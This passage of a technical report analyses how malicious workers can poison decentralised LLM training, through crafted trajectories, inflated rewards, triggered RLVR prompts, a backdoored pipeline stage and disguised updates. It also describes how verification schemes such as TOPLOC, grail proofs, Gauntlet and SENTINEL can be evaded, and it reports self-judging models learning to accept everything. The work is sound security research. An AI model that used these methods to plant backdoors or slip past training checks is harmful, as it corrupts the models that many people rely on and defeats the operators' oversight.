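That separate test compared four judges on 100 malicious trajectories of each kind and on correct solutions from the dataset:

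| Judge | False equations accepted | Slogans accepted | Good solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, writes a criticism first | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion parameters, gives only a verdict | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters, writes a criticism first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, writes a criticism first | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, was best at maths but accepted more than a third of the slogans, often without mentioning them in its criticism. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models concentrate on the task and ignore irrelevant additions. The judge may instead have been stricter about everything, because it also rejected a quarter of the good solutions. A network that used it would throw away a lot of honest work.

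Blagoev and colleagues say that a judge of this size is enough for models of any size, because the difficulty of judging a text doesn't depend on which model wrote it. That seems reasonable for school maths. But larger models usually train on harder problems, and a small judge may not be able to follow a correct solution to them, let alone find a deliberate flaw in it. An attacker could also write text that gets the judge to approve it. Blagoev and colleagues mention this weakness but leave it for future work.

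The judge did not stop the long-answer attack, because a long correct solution contains nothing for it to flag. Blagoev and colleagues recommend a length limit suited to the task.

They also tried to avoid using a second model by having each model judge the text it received. At first the models wrote mostly gibberish and rarely reached a verdict. Later they accepted everything. Training rewarded a model for learning from high-scoring text but gave no feedback on whether its verdicts were right, so accepting everything was the best strategy it could learn.

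Rewarding each token separately, instead of giving the whole answer one reward, would address the cause directly. A correct solution could then keep its reward even if a slogan inserted into the answer did not. Blagoev and colleagues consider this the ideal defence but impractical for now, because the scoring model would already have to understand the task well enough to assess every token.

### The comparison with federated learning

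In an appendix, Blagoev and colleagues compare federated learning with the vertical setting of their system when all machines have the same model. Each machine's prompts and correct answers correspond to a federated client's labelled data, and the reward rule corresponds to the loss function.

The analogy is helpful for data poisoning, but it leaves out who applies the loss function or reward rule, which is the most important difference here. Blagoev and colleagues didn't run a gradient attack in the same system, so their results don't measure how much stronger one would be.

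Separate experiments allow only a rough comparison. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, one scaled update from one client in 100 immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100%. The slogan attack needed about 40 iterations and 3,840 malicious trajectories, a quarter of all the text. The attacker restricted to text took longer and had to supply a much larger share of the contributions, but the final success rate was about the same.

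Their blog post adds that the usual federated defences can't be applied directly, because those defences compare updates and the machines exchange text instead. This obstacle is more practical than fundamental, since the receiver could compute a gradient from each sender's text.

The paper considers discarding trajectories with unusual rewards, another idea from federated learning. Early in training, however, correct answers are rare, so their rewards are unusual, and the model needs those answers to learn. Filtering them out would hurt honest training without reliably removing malicious text.

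### From a small experiment to INTELLECT-2

Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model more than 20 times as large as the main one here, with quite different settings. Blagoev and colleagues used a learning rate about 67 times as high. That ratio exaggerates the difference in speed, because by the earlier calculation INTELLECT-2 could have matched the slogan attack's parameter movement in about five days.

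The experiments also had no limit on the importance ratio, though a limit would have had no effect with one update per batch. INTELLECT-2's limit would mainly delay the poisoning. If a token's probability rose by 20% per batch, it would go from one in a million to one half after 72 batches, or a little over a day.

Three other differences probably matter more.

The first is the model that training started from. The maths model was a base model, which had no training in answering questions and at first wrote mostly gibberish. The attacker's polished solutions were among the few that earned any reward, so the model learned the answer format, the method and the slogan together. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning and could solve many of the problems. That would have left an attacker with much less influence in shared groups, but it would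 have made less difference in whole groups.

Trajectories in INTELLECT-2 were also far longer. A six-token slogan makes up 3% of a 200-token solution but only 0.1% of a 6,000-token one, and its weight in a loss that averages over tokens shrinks in proportion. An attacker could make up for this by repeating the slogan throughout the solution, as with the nonsense words, but that would make it easier to notice.

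Finally, 25% is a large share. In INTELLECT-2, it would have meant 1,024 trajectories per batch and required about a quarter of the network's generating capacity. A worker with 1% would have supplied about 37,000 trajectories in two weeks, almost ten times as many as the slogan attack needed, but they would have been mixed with far more text from honest workers. Only the false-equation test suggests that such small shares could be enough, and in that test the attacker chose its questions.

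The malicious machine also took part in every iteration, so the experiments don't show whether the behaviours would fade after it left. Later training on trusted data might suppress them without removing them. Sanderson and colleagues found this with a backdoor they inserted by poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples in a model's supervised training. Training on clean preference data then reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. When they also poisoned 1% of the preference data, the rate in a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose to 100%. Poisoning the preference data alone took 2% to reach the same rate. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on a slogan learned through GRPO.

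A live test isn't currently possible on Gensyn's peer network, the system closest to these experiments. According to Gensyn's documentation, the company is running no official swarms, its name for groups of peers that train together.

### Poisoned prompts instead of poisoned trajectories

In *Backdoors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker with nearly the opposite powers. The attacker only adds about 200 prompts, with correct answers, to a training set of 8,000 to 13,000 problems. The model in training writes all the trajectories, and the trainer scores them with its normal rule.

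Each added prompt combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request and a trigger. When the model refuses the harmful request, the prompt leads it to stop before solving the problem, so it earns no reward. It gets the full reward if it complies and also solves the problem. Training therefore makes refusals less likely when the trigger is present, even though the reward rule works as intended.

Guo and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The attack raised the rate of harmful responses to prompts with the trigger from 9–25% to 60–76%. Without the trigger, the attacked models were about as safe as models trained on clean data, and they learned their ordinary tasks equally well. Using 200 poisoned prompts had a similar effect in training sets of different sizes, so the number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share.

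These results remove some of the doubt about learning rates. Guo and colleagues used a rate of $10^{-6}$, about three times INTELLECT-2's, and a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. Five passes over the maths problems in batches of 256 make about 160 batches, so with one update per batch, a parameter would have moved by roughly 0.00016 at most. INTELLECT-2's settings allow that much movement in 67 batches, or about one day. Low learning rates and ratio clipping evidently don't prevent a model from learning a backdoor. However, this attacker had an advantage that a trajectory worker lacks, because the model's own attempts supplied all the malicious text.

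Supervised training on harmful answers needed only about 50 examples to implant a similar backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter model, but the backdoor from reinforcement learning generalised better. On harmful tasks unlike those in training, it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 39% for supervised training with the same 200 samples. It was also harder to remove. Two defences designed for backdoors reduced the supervised version's success rate to between 24% and 29%, but the reinforcement learning version still succeeded at least 57% of the time. The attack's main weakness is that its trigger is a long set of instructions, which a developer could find more easily than a short phrase.

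Workers in INTELLECT-2 couldn't have used this method because they didn't supply the prompts. Someone else might have, since Jaghouar and colleagues took their 285,000 problems from existing collections. But 200 prompts would have been less than 0.1% of the total, and in two weeks the model would have seen each about once instead of five times. In SAPO, the sender provides the prompts, the answers and the completions, so a malicious peer could combine both attacks.

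Sanderson and colleagues describe GRPO as robust to poisoned preference data "by construction". They reason that the policy writes its own trajectories and a fixed rule scores them, so training uses no outside preferences that an attacker could corrupt. They mention the attacks by Blagoev and colleagues but exclude them because their own analysis assumes that a trusted provider does all the computing. The claim is correct within those limits, but it covers only preference data. A central trainer with trusted machines may still take its prompts and answers from strangers, as in the attack by Guo and colleagues.

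## What running rollout networks check, and what they leave to the worker

In the experiments with slogans and false equations, honest machines trained on any text they received unless the researchers added a defence. A network that pays strangers needs stricter checks, if only because a worker could submit text that took little compute to generate and still get paid. INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0 both check several things about each submission. The smaller of the two, grail-v0, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths in windows of about six minutes, with payments through Bittensor, a blockchain network. The table draws on the descriptions by Jaghouar and colleagues and Templar Research.

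| Check | INTELLECT-2 | grail-v0 | What a worker can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | TOPLOC proof | grail proof | Submit text without running the current model on it |
| Token probabilities | No second cluster near zero | Normal 10th percentile and median | Let a smaller model write most of the text |
| Ending | Maximum length, or an end token with a probability above 0.1 | Maximum length, or an end token with a plausible probability | Stop early to save work |
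| Prompt | Drawn from a fixed seed | Must match the assigned prompt | Answer only easy or useful prompts |
| Reward | Must lie within set bounds | Must match the validator's own result | Report extreme rewards (INTELLECT-2) or any false reward (grail-v0) |
| Log-probabilities | Trainer computes its own | Must match the validator's own values | Falsify the importance ratio |

Validators in both networks check only a random sample of the text. INTELLECT-2 penalised a worker that failed a check and removed it from the pool, while grail-v0 bans it for about two hours. These checks deter workers that cheat to save compute, because they have to cheat on most of their text to save much. They are weaker against a patient poisoner. If 5% of a worker's trajectories would fail and validators check 20 of them, all 20 pass 36% of the time.

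### What a hidden-state proof establishes

When a language model processes a token, it computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that depends on the model's weights and all the text so far. Workers send a short fingerprint of these numbers with their text. The validator runs its own copy of the model over the finished text and checks the results against the fingerprint. Because it can process all the tokens at once, a TOPLOC validator can work up to 100 times faster than the worker that wrote the text.

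The comparison has to tolerate small differences, because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders and round the results differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and produced 80 different texts.

INTELLECT-2's workers stored a TOPLOC fingerprint for every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1%. The grail proof works in three steps:

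1. Take the 32 largest entries of the hidden state, ignoring their signs.
2. Round each entry to one of 16 size classes, keeping its sign.
3. Multiply each class number by a random coefficient between −127 and 127, and add up the results.

With only three entries, for example, class numbers of 12, −9 and 7 and coefficients of 50, −20 and 31 give 600 + 180 + 217 = 997. If rounding noise changes the 7 to a 6, the sum is 966. The validator accepts this difference of 31 because its tolerance is at least 50.

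Templar Research calculates that a random guess at one position succeeds 0.16% of the time, and that guessing 16 positions is as hard as guessing a 148-bit key. This calculation treats all possible sums as equally likely. But sums of 32 random terms cluster around zero, so always guessing zero would succeed at least 1.3% of the time at each position. Guessing 16 positions is therefore at most about as hard as guessing a 100-bit key, which is still infeasible.

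However, a poisoner doesn't need to guess because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone can write arbitrary text, run the correct model over it and obtain a perfect fingerprint. The proof shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it generated it, so a correct solution with a slogan in it would pass.

### The two manipulations on grail

Early in grail's deployment, workers exploited this gap in two ways. Some had a smaller, cheaper model write the text and used the required model only to compute the hidden states. Others changed the first few tokens of an answer to include a shortcut or reveal the solution. Templar Research reports that answers then became much shorter, because the model no longer had to work out the solution.

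The altered openings are a case of workers submitting crafted text to a running network. If an answer with such an opening was correct, it earned a reward, and training on it would have made such openings more likely. The workers probably wanted money rather than influence over the model, since shorter answers take less time and the network pays by volume. Templar Research doesn't say how much of this text reached the trainer or whether the model learned to write such openings.

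The operators responded by checking token probabilities. The validator computes how likely the required model was to choose each token, then checks the 10th percentile of these probabilities and, in harder cases, the median. It does this for the whole answer and separately for its opening. Honestly generated text sometimes fails, so a worker is banned only if a significant fraction of its sampled trajectories fail in the same window.

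A few unusual tokens barely change a percentile. If six tokens in a 1,000-token answer have a probability near zero, the 10th percentile of the whole answer is roughly the 9.5th percentile of the other tokens. The separate test of the opening would help only if the unusual tokens were in the opening. INTELLECT-2's test has a similar weakness, because six tokens out of 6,000 don't form a visible cluster near zero. Both tests suit their original purpose of catching a different model. A limit on every token, like the one Blagoev and colleagues tested, is better at catching slogans.

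### How much choice of prompts remains

INTELLECT-2 computed the seed for a worker's prompts by multiplying the worker's address by the step number and adding the number of files it had already submitted in that step. A worker that wanted different prompts had to either submit a file for the current ones or sit out the rest of the step. But anyone who knows the formula can calculate an address's seeds in advance, so someone able to register many addresses might gain some choice of prompts.

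The project's code repository, one-covenant's *grail*, describes a less predictable method that derives the problems from a public source of random numbers and the latest blockchain entry. A worker can't know either of these far in advance.

Workers on Grail may still be able to withhold trajectories. According to Grail's *Miner Setup*, the standard worker software drops a whole group of 16 trajectories if the proof for any one of them fails. Validators must therefore accept some missing groups, so a worker could presumably drop others because of their content.

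### Who computed the rewards

INTELLECT-2 gave workers some control over rewards as well as trajectories. In their launch announcement, Jaghouar and colleagues write that workers collect trajectories and "compute the corresponding rewards". For programming problems, workers ran the model's code themselves, and validators checked only that the reported rewards and advantages were within the expected range.

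*Peeking Under the Hood of prime-rl*, a blog post by kevinbdsouza (2025), goes through the training code file by file with the help of OpenAI's o3 model. According to the post, workers write rewards into the file they upload, and the trainer reads the advantages from that file and recomputes only the log-probabilities. The post contains mistakes, such as describing TOPLOC as a reward for answer length, but it agrees with the operators' own description on this point, so INTELLECT-2 very probably trained on advantages that workers had reported.

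The published description doesn't give the bounds, but they must have allowed honest values. In a group of 16, an honest advantage can be as high as 3.87. A malicious worker could therefore have reported 3.87 for a wrong answer, and training would have made that answer more likely. Honest scoring, the main protection against sabotage in the earlier sections, would not have applied to that worker's text.

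False advantages also strengthen a worker's influence on the policy. In the earlier yes-or-no model, which assumed advantages of 1 and −1, a worker with 1% of the trajectories could permanently establish a behaviour that lowered the success rate by up to one percentage point. With advantages of 3.87 and −3.87, that limit rises to about four percentage points. Checking that each group's advantages follow from its rewards would restore the lower limit, but a worker could still swap right and wrong answers.

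The trainer itself could have scored most of the workers' text with little compute. Of INTELLECT-2's 285,000 problems, 259,000 were maths problems, which can be scored by comparing the final answer with the correct one. The other 26,000 were programming problems, and scoring those centrally means running untrusted code on trusted machines. This requires strong isolation, but so does running the code on the workers' machines.

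Later designs give workers less control. Validators in grail-v0 compute the reward themselves and reject a worker's result if its reward differs from theirs. According to newer documentation for *prime rl*, the Prime Intellect software used to train INTELLECT-2, a central process computes the advantages.

grail-v0 also checks the log-probabilities that workers report, but it uses them differently. Instead of clipping each token's importance ratio, it clips one average ratio for the whole answer. Suppose a six-token slogan appears in a 1,000-token answer and each of its tokens has become 100 times as likely. If nothing else has changed, the average ratio is $100^{6/1000}$, or about 1.03. This is well within the usual DAPO limit of 1.28, whereas a limit on each token would have stopped the slogan's growth in that batch much earlier. A narrower range for the average ratio would restore some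 of this protection.

### Training on text before anyone has checked it

INTELLECT-2's trainer read only files that validators had accepted. In grail-v0, training and checking happen at the same time. If a worker writes text in window 10, the trainer uses it in window 11 while validators are still checking it. The trainer limits the risk by taking text only from workers with a good record.

Templar Research argues that this is safe because a trusted worker that starts cheating can affect only one window of training, which didn't destabilize learning in its experiments. A model can indeed change only slightly in one window. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes later grail runs with 7-billion-parameter models, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and up to eight updates per window, so a typical parameter can move by about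 0.000008 in a window. In the slogan experiments, a parameter could have moved about 100 times as far before the slogan appeared in almost every answer. One window is probably not enough to teach a model a new slogan.

But the change remains after the window ends. The ban stops new text from the worker, and Templar Research doesn't describe restoring an earlier version of the model. Honest training may correct a behaviour that lowers the reward, but the reward doesn't push it to remove a harmless-looking phrase. A worker that repeatedly cheats and returns could therefore build on its earlier progress. If it supplied 25% of the text for one window and then sat out a ban of 20 windows, its average share would be about 1.2%. The share would be lower still because the worker would also have to regain the trainer's trust.

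The later runs make the one-window limit less certain. Their trainer keeps trajectories from several windows in a buffer and samples from it repeatedly, prioritizing newer text. Unless the trainer deletes a banned worker's text from the buffer, one window of bad text can affect several windows of training.

The limit also depends on detection. Text that passes every check can influence training in every window for as long as the worker takes part. Manipulated text can do the same if too few of the worker's sampled trajectories fail the probability test to trigger a ban.

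Accuracy is the evidence that cheating didn't destabilize learning. In grail-v0's main run, the model's success rate on a first attempt rose from about 3% to 41%, with similar curves on training and held-out problems. A comparison run without outside workers gave similar results. This suggests the system learns well despite delayed checks. It doesn't show that the text was free of bias, because even Blagoev and colleagues' false equations barely changed the average reward during training.

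Waiting for the validators would probably do little harm to training. grail-v0 made about three updates per window, so its text would be about three updates older. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a small model learned equally well from text up to four steps old, and their validators usually finished within a minute. grail-v0 already used text up to eight updates old, beyond what that test covered, but Shen and colleagues reported stable training with much older text.

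### Pay by volume and the largest workers

The earlier calculations often assumed a worker with 1% of the trajectories, but some workers on grail-v0 supplied much more. A single high-end GPU running the standard software produces about 128 trajectories per window, while the most productive worker submitted more than 7,000.

Templar Research encourages workers to produce many valid trajectories by setting each worker's pay in proportion to the fourth power of its share of them. A worker that writes 55 times as many as another earns about nine million times as much. The rule discourages people from registering the same hardware as several workers, because two workers with half the output each would together earn only an eighth as much as one worker with all of it. An attacker that cares about influence rather than money can ignore the pay, but the scores that determine it also help determine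 which workers the trainer trusts.

The largest worker's share is hard to establish exactly. The trainer used about 440 groups of 16 per window, or 7,040 trajectories, and the network produced three to four times as many as the trainer could use, which implies a total of 21,000 to 28,000. If these figures describe the same period, the largest worker wrote between a quarter and a third of the text, at least as large a share as the attacker had in most of the experiments by Blagoev and colleagues.

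Larger models don't necessarily need more contributors. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, each batch contained 512 trajectories, so the eight updates in a window used at most 4,096. In a benchmark Grail reports, one machine with eight GPUs generated 4,477 trajectories per window with a model of this size. In principle, one such machine could generate every trajectory the trainer used.

grail-v0's text selection could increase a worker's share further. The trainer discards groups with identical rewards and ranks the rest, preferring groups with a high reward per token and large differences between advantages. A worker that writes whole groups can influence both measures. Since the trainer keeps roughly 30% of the text, a worker with 10% of all trajectories could supply up to about a third of those used.

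One advantage of concentration is that the operator can inspect a few large workers closely. The operator's safety then depends heavily on whether those workers are honest and have secured their own machines.

### Choosing among genuine samples

Even if a check guaranteed that the policy had generated every submitted trajectory, a worker could still generate $N$ answers to a prompt and submit the one that best suited its purpose. The attacker did this to make models write longer answers.

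There is a limit to how far this can shift the text. Let $u$ be the fraction of the policy's answers that the worker likes less than a given one. For a randomly generated answer, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of $N$, the probability density is $Nu^{N-1}$, so high values become much more common. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is then

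$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Choosing one answer out of $N$ can cause a shift of at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$ nats, whatever rule the worker uses. Ties between answers lower this maximum. For $N=8$ it is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.2 nats, and for the 80 attempts in the long-answer attack it is about 3.4 nats.

A worker can't realistically introduce a slogan by selecting among the policy's samples. If the policy writes a phrase with probability $10^{-12}$, a worker that always includes it shifts the distribution by at least 27.6 nats. The worker would need about a trillion attempts per answer to find the phrase by sampling.

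Common habits are much easier to spread. Suppose a habit has no effect on the reward, and the worker writes whole groups. For each right answer it needs, the worker generates $N$ right answers and picks one with the habit if there is one. For each wrong answer, it generates $N$ wrong answers and picks one without the habit if there is one. The next table shows how strongly this pushes the policy toward the habit in the yes-or-no model, as a percentage of the push the worker could achieve with invented text.

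| How often the policy already shows the habit | Best of 8 | Best of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 34% | 98% |
| 50% | 99% | 100% |

If a habit already appears in one out of 20 answers, a worker who chooses among eight attempts can push the policy toward it about a third as strongly as one who invents the text. This effect grows as the habit becomes more common. The limit of 1.2 nats applies to each answer relative to the current policy, so it doesn't limit the total change over many batches.

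However, a worker that submits only one in eight of the answers it generates needs eight times as much computing to keep its share of the text. If it submitted an eighth as much text instead, its pay on grail-v0 would fall to about 1/4,096 of what it was. That should discourage workers who want to earn money, but not an attacker with money to spend.

### Fixing the random choices

A network can remove most of this freedom by assigning the seed for the random numbers that a worker uses to generate text. Many programs choose each token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. A validator with the seed can reproduce these numbers and check whether the worker chose the right token.

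Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in such a check. Where they differed, usually only two or three alternatives were plausible. A few thousand tokens from an 8-billion-parameter model were enough to detect a wrong seed or a slightly higher sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The small temperature change was harder to detect in a 30-billion-parameter model when honest machines used different types of GPU.

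The protection depends on the network assigning the seeds, because a worker that chose its own could try many and submit the best result. Grail lists the temperature and maximum length among the settings its trainer publishes, but not a sampling seed.

A worker would still have a small amount of choice. At a match rate of 98%, honest machines disagree on about 120 tokens in a 6,000-token answer. A worker could probably choose a different token at one of these points and let the model continue from there, and a validator that averages over many tokens might not detect the change. The worker could also withhold whole answers if the network allowed gaps.

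Mathematical proofs of the whole computation could in principle close the gap left by numerical differences, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 6,000-token answer would take about six months.

Reproducible sampling has already worked in an open network, though not for reinforcement learning. In Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), contributors with 1,253 GPUs generated four million answers for a public dataset in three days. The network checked their sampling as well as their hidden states, which took about a twenty-fifth as much work as generating the text again. Validators penalised workers 37 times, all of which the company counts as false alarms.

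### What an operator would not notice

If that count is right, the validators caught no actual cheaters in four million answers. There may have been none, or the checks may have been unable to detect their cheating. The number of penalties isn't enough to tell which.

The manipulations on grail were discovered because they had visible effects, such as much shorter answers. A worker that inserted a phrase into otherwise normal solutions would affect neither their length nor their accuracy, so the manipulation could go unnoticed and unreported.

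Experience with decentralised reinforcement learning is also limited. Blagoev and colleagues mention only a few deployments, all for testing. grail's later runs used anonymous workers and improved accuracy by about 50 percentage points on both maths and code, but its future is uncertain. Its operator, Covenant AI, left Bittensor on 10 April 2026, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*. Attackers also have little to gain from poisoning small research models, so a lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence about the risk to a network training a model that many people will use.

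Operators could get better evidence by running a malicious worker of their own and measuring how much of its target behaviour reaches the model. They could also train a second model on trusted machines and compare what the two models write. Templar Research had such a second model from its comparison run, but compared only the two models' accuracy.

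## What running networks need when workers send gradients or activations

Covenant AI, the company that ran grail, also organised an open run in which workers computed the parameter changes themselves. *Covenant-72B* reports that an average of 17 workers per round pre-trained a model on 1.1 trillion tokens, and that at least 70 contributed over the run. Each worker needed a machine with at least eight high-end GPUs. In every round, a worker trained for 20 minutes on its own text and uploaded a compressed update, calculated to be about 2 GB.

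The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Open participation evidently didn't stop the model from learning, but benchmark scores don't show whether anyone also trained a hidden behavior into it.

An operator can search a trajectory for a slogan, but can't search the billions of numbers in an update for one. It also can't check the update by recomputing it, because the network lets workers use extra data or different settings if this improves their results.

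### How Gauntlet scores an update

Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet to decide which updates to accept. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, explain the original version, which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. A validator does the following:

1. It runs cheap checks on many workers. An update has to arrive on time and in the right format, and a few parameters from the worker's model have to match the validator's copy. Each failure cuts part of the worker's score by a quarter.
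2. It picks five workers at random and measures how much each one's update improves the model on a small random sample of text.
3. It ranks the five and adjusts their long-term ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games. Raw results vary too much between rounds to be useful alone.
4. It checks whether each of the five trained on the text assigned to it. An honest update should improve the model more on that text than on other text, while a copied update should improve both about equally.
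5. It combines the results of these tests into one score per worker. The 15 workers with the highest scores get equal weight, and the rest get none.

With $L$ for the loss and $\Delta_i$ for the worker's update, the second step computes

$$\text{LossScore}_i = L(\theta_t) - L(\theta_t + \beta\Delta_i)$$

where $\beta$ makes the test step smaller than a real one. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003.

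All participants then rescale the 15 updates to the same length and average them. They keep only the sign of each entry in the average, so every parameter moves up or down by the same amount.

Covenant-72B accepted up to 20 workers per round and scaled updates relative to their median length. It also dropped the sign step.

### What a malicious update can still do

Giving every update the same length prevents model replacement, much as norm bounding does. The loss test alone wouldn't have prevented it in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, because the validator tested only the signs of an update's entries. Multiplying an update by 100 leaves its signs, and therefore its score, unchanged.

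A single worker then has one fifteenth of the total weight, or about 6% in an average round of Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the score may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a worker can send one bad update before its score falls. The second risk is common because the design allows five tests per round but accepts 15 updates, so at least ten enter the average untested.

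A hidden behaviour is harder to catch because it barely affects the loss on ordinary text. Suppose a worker's update has length 1 and combines an honest part of length 0.8 with a backdoor part of length 0.6 at a right angle to it. If the backdoor part doesn't affect the loss, the update's score is only about 20% lower than a fully honest update's.

The worker could probably make up the difference by training on more text. In a simulation by Lidin and colleagues, a worker with twice the usual data clearly outscored the others. Competition in Covenant-72B was also limited, since on average the network accepted 16.9 of the 24.4 workers active in a round.

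The run lasted an estimated 5,500 rounds, so a patient attacker would have had many chances to add to its backdoor. Lidin and colleagues simulated a worker that had fallen behind but not one trying to plant a backdoor, which leaves open how well Gauntlet resists such an attack.

### Workers that hold only some of the layers

Every worker in Covenant-72B needed a full copy of the model. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by dividing the model's layers into consecutive stages and giving each worker one. The first stage processes the text and passes its activations, the numbers its layers produce, to the next stage. After the last stage computes the loss, gradients travel back through the stages, and each worker uses them to update its own layers.

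The company Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs, in a run called Node-0. According to Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, the run had only a "weak form" of verification that checked the integrity of the workers' code. Checks on what each stage computed were still to come.

This design gives workers direct access to parameters. In Node-0, several workers held copies of the same stage and averaged their gradients, and sometimes their parameters. A new worker downloaded its layers from an existing one. A malicious worker could have given newcomers altered layers unless the network compared them with another copy.

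### A backdoor planted from one stage

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, tested what an attacker can do by controlling a single stage. They split a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and gave the attacker the second. The other workers were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance. The attacker could not see the prompts or the answers, so it could not poison the data.

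Before the run, the attacker trained its own copy of the public base model to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger word, changing only the layers it would later control. During the run, it gradually added the resulting changes to those layers.

The final model gave safe responses to only 6% of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with about 80% for a model trained without the attack. The loss on finance conversations hardly changed. Even after further safety training, the backdoor worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. When the attacker added the whole change at the start instead, safety training removed it.

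Limiting the size of parameter changes might not have helped. The attacker trained its change for 500 steps at the same learning rate as the 750-step main run. By the earlier calculation for Adam, the parameters would have moved no further than ordinary fine-tuning could move them.

This attacker wrote the behaviour straight into a quarter of the layers, whereas the slogan attacker in the experiments by Blagoev and colleagues had to wait for other machines' updates to train the behaviour into the model. But this attacker was the only worker holding its stage. If seven honest workers had held copies of the same layers, averaging might have diluted its changes. Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to future work.

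### Comparing activations with their recent average

Researchers at Pluralis have developed a defence against workers that try to disrupt a pipeline. In Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, trusted verifiers sit between the stages and inspect every message. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations from a stage:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar h_t$$

where $\bar h_t$ is the average activation at step $t$. It keeps a similar average for gradients. It then measures how far each worker's message is from the running average in four ways, including the share of entries with the opposite sign. If any distance is unusual compared with recent honest ones, the verifier flags the worker. A worker is out after five violations, or after one extreme violation, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel a violation.

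In most tests, 25% or 37.5% of the workers at each stage were malicious. They sent random numbers, old messages, values with altered signs or subtle noise. The table shows some results. Without an attack, a model of the first kind reached a loss of 3.82 and a 4-billion-parameter model reached 3.67.

| Test | Malicious workers caught | Share of caught workers that were malicious | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
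| 0.6 billion parameters, mixed attacks | 92% | 84% | 3.83 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, reversed gradients | 0% | None caught | 3.89 |
| 1.2 billion parameters, old activations | 100% | 37.5% | 3.77 |
| 4 billion parameters, mixed activation attacks | 69% | 95% | 3.71 |

Without verification, several of these attacks raised the smaller model's loss above 7. SENTINEL also kept training stable on 128 separate cloud machines, although it caught only 67% of the attackers there when they altered both activations and gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attackers who escape detection do little damage, and the losses mostly support this, but attackers that reversed their gradients escaped detection completely and continued to slow training slightly. In the third row's test, more than half of the workers flagged as attackers were honest.

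These results assume that the operator can trust the verifiers and the workers holding the first and last layers, and that more than half of the workers at every other stage are honest. The defence doesn't cover cheating when workers average their parameter gradients. Training must also begin with a warm-up period in which every worker is honest, because the verifiers need reliable averages. The warm-up took 1,000 of 5,000 steps in the main experiments. A longer run might need a smaller fraction, but the operator still has to provide a complete pipeline of its own at first.

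A network that assigns workers to stages at random may not get an honest majority at every stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a bound on how many malicious workers such a network can tolerate. For 16 stages of eight workers, as in their main experiments, the bound doesn't guarantee an honest majority at every stage with 95% confidence, however few attackers there are. With 100 workers per stage, it allows about a third to be malicious. The experiments avoided this problem by placing the same number of attackers at each stage. If a quarter of the 128 workers were malicious and the network assigned workers at random, the chance that at least one stage had no honest majority would exceed 80%.

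SENTINEL also isn't designed to detect backdoors. The altered layers in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues behaved almost normally without the trigger, and ordinary training text may never contain it. A verifier that compares activations on that text would probably detect little unusual.

### What each check costs, and what one failure does

The three kinds of network need quite different checks.

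| Workers send | What the operator checks | Main cost | Effect of one missed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | The model that processed the text, its token probabilities, the prompt and the reward | Running the model over a sample of the text | Bad text enters a batch, but the trainer limits the step |
| Model updates, with Gauntlet | The length of every update, and the effect of a sample on the loss | Running the full model with and without each sampled update | A bad update enters the average with about 6% of the weight |
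| Activations and gradients, with SENTINEL | Every message between stages | Trusted verifiers, an honest warm-up, and trusted first and last layers | Bad activations affect all later layers in that pass |

Checking a sample is reasonable for trajectories because a few bad ones can move the model only slightly. It would be risky in a pipeline, where some attacks ruin training within a few steps, so Dolatabadi and colleagues check every message. Repeating all the work on a second set of machines would catch every attack they tested, but it would halve training speed.

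The verifiers are cheap. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the price of one at $0.154 per hour, compared with $1.212 for a worker with a GPU, so 32 verifiers for 128 workers would add about 3% to the cost of the workers. The warm-up and the trusted layers probably cost more.

A single missed attack can also make later checks less reliable. If the network routes work through a pipeline at random, one undetected attacker can distort the running averages of many verifiers, which may then start flagging honest workers. In a trajectory network, a validator tests each worker's text independently of text from others, so a missed attack doesn't weaken the next check in this way.

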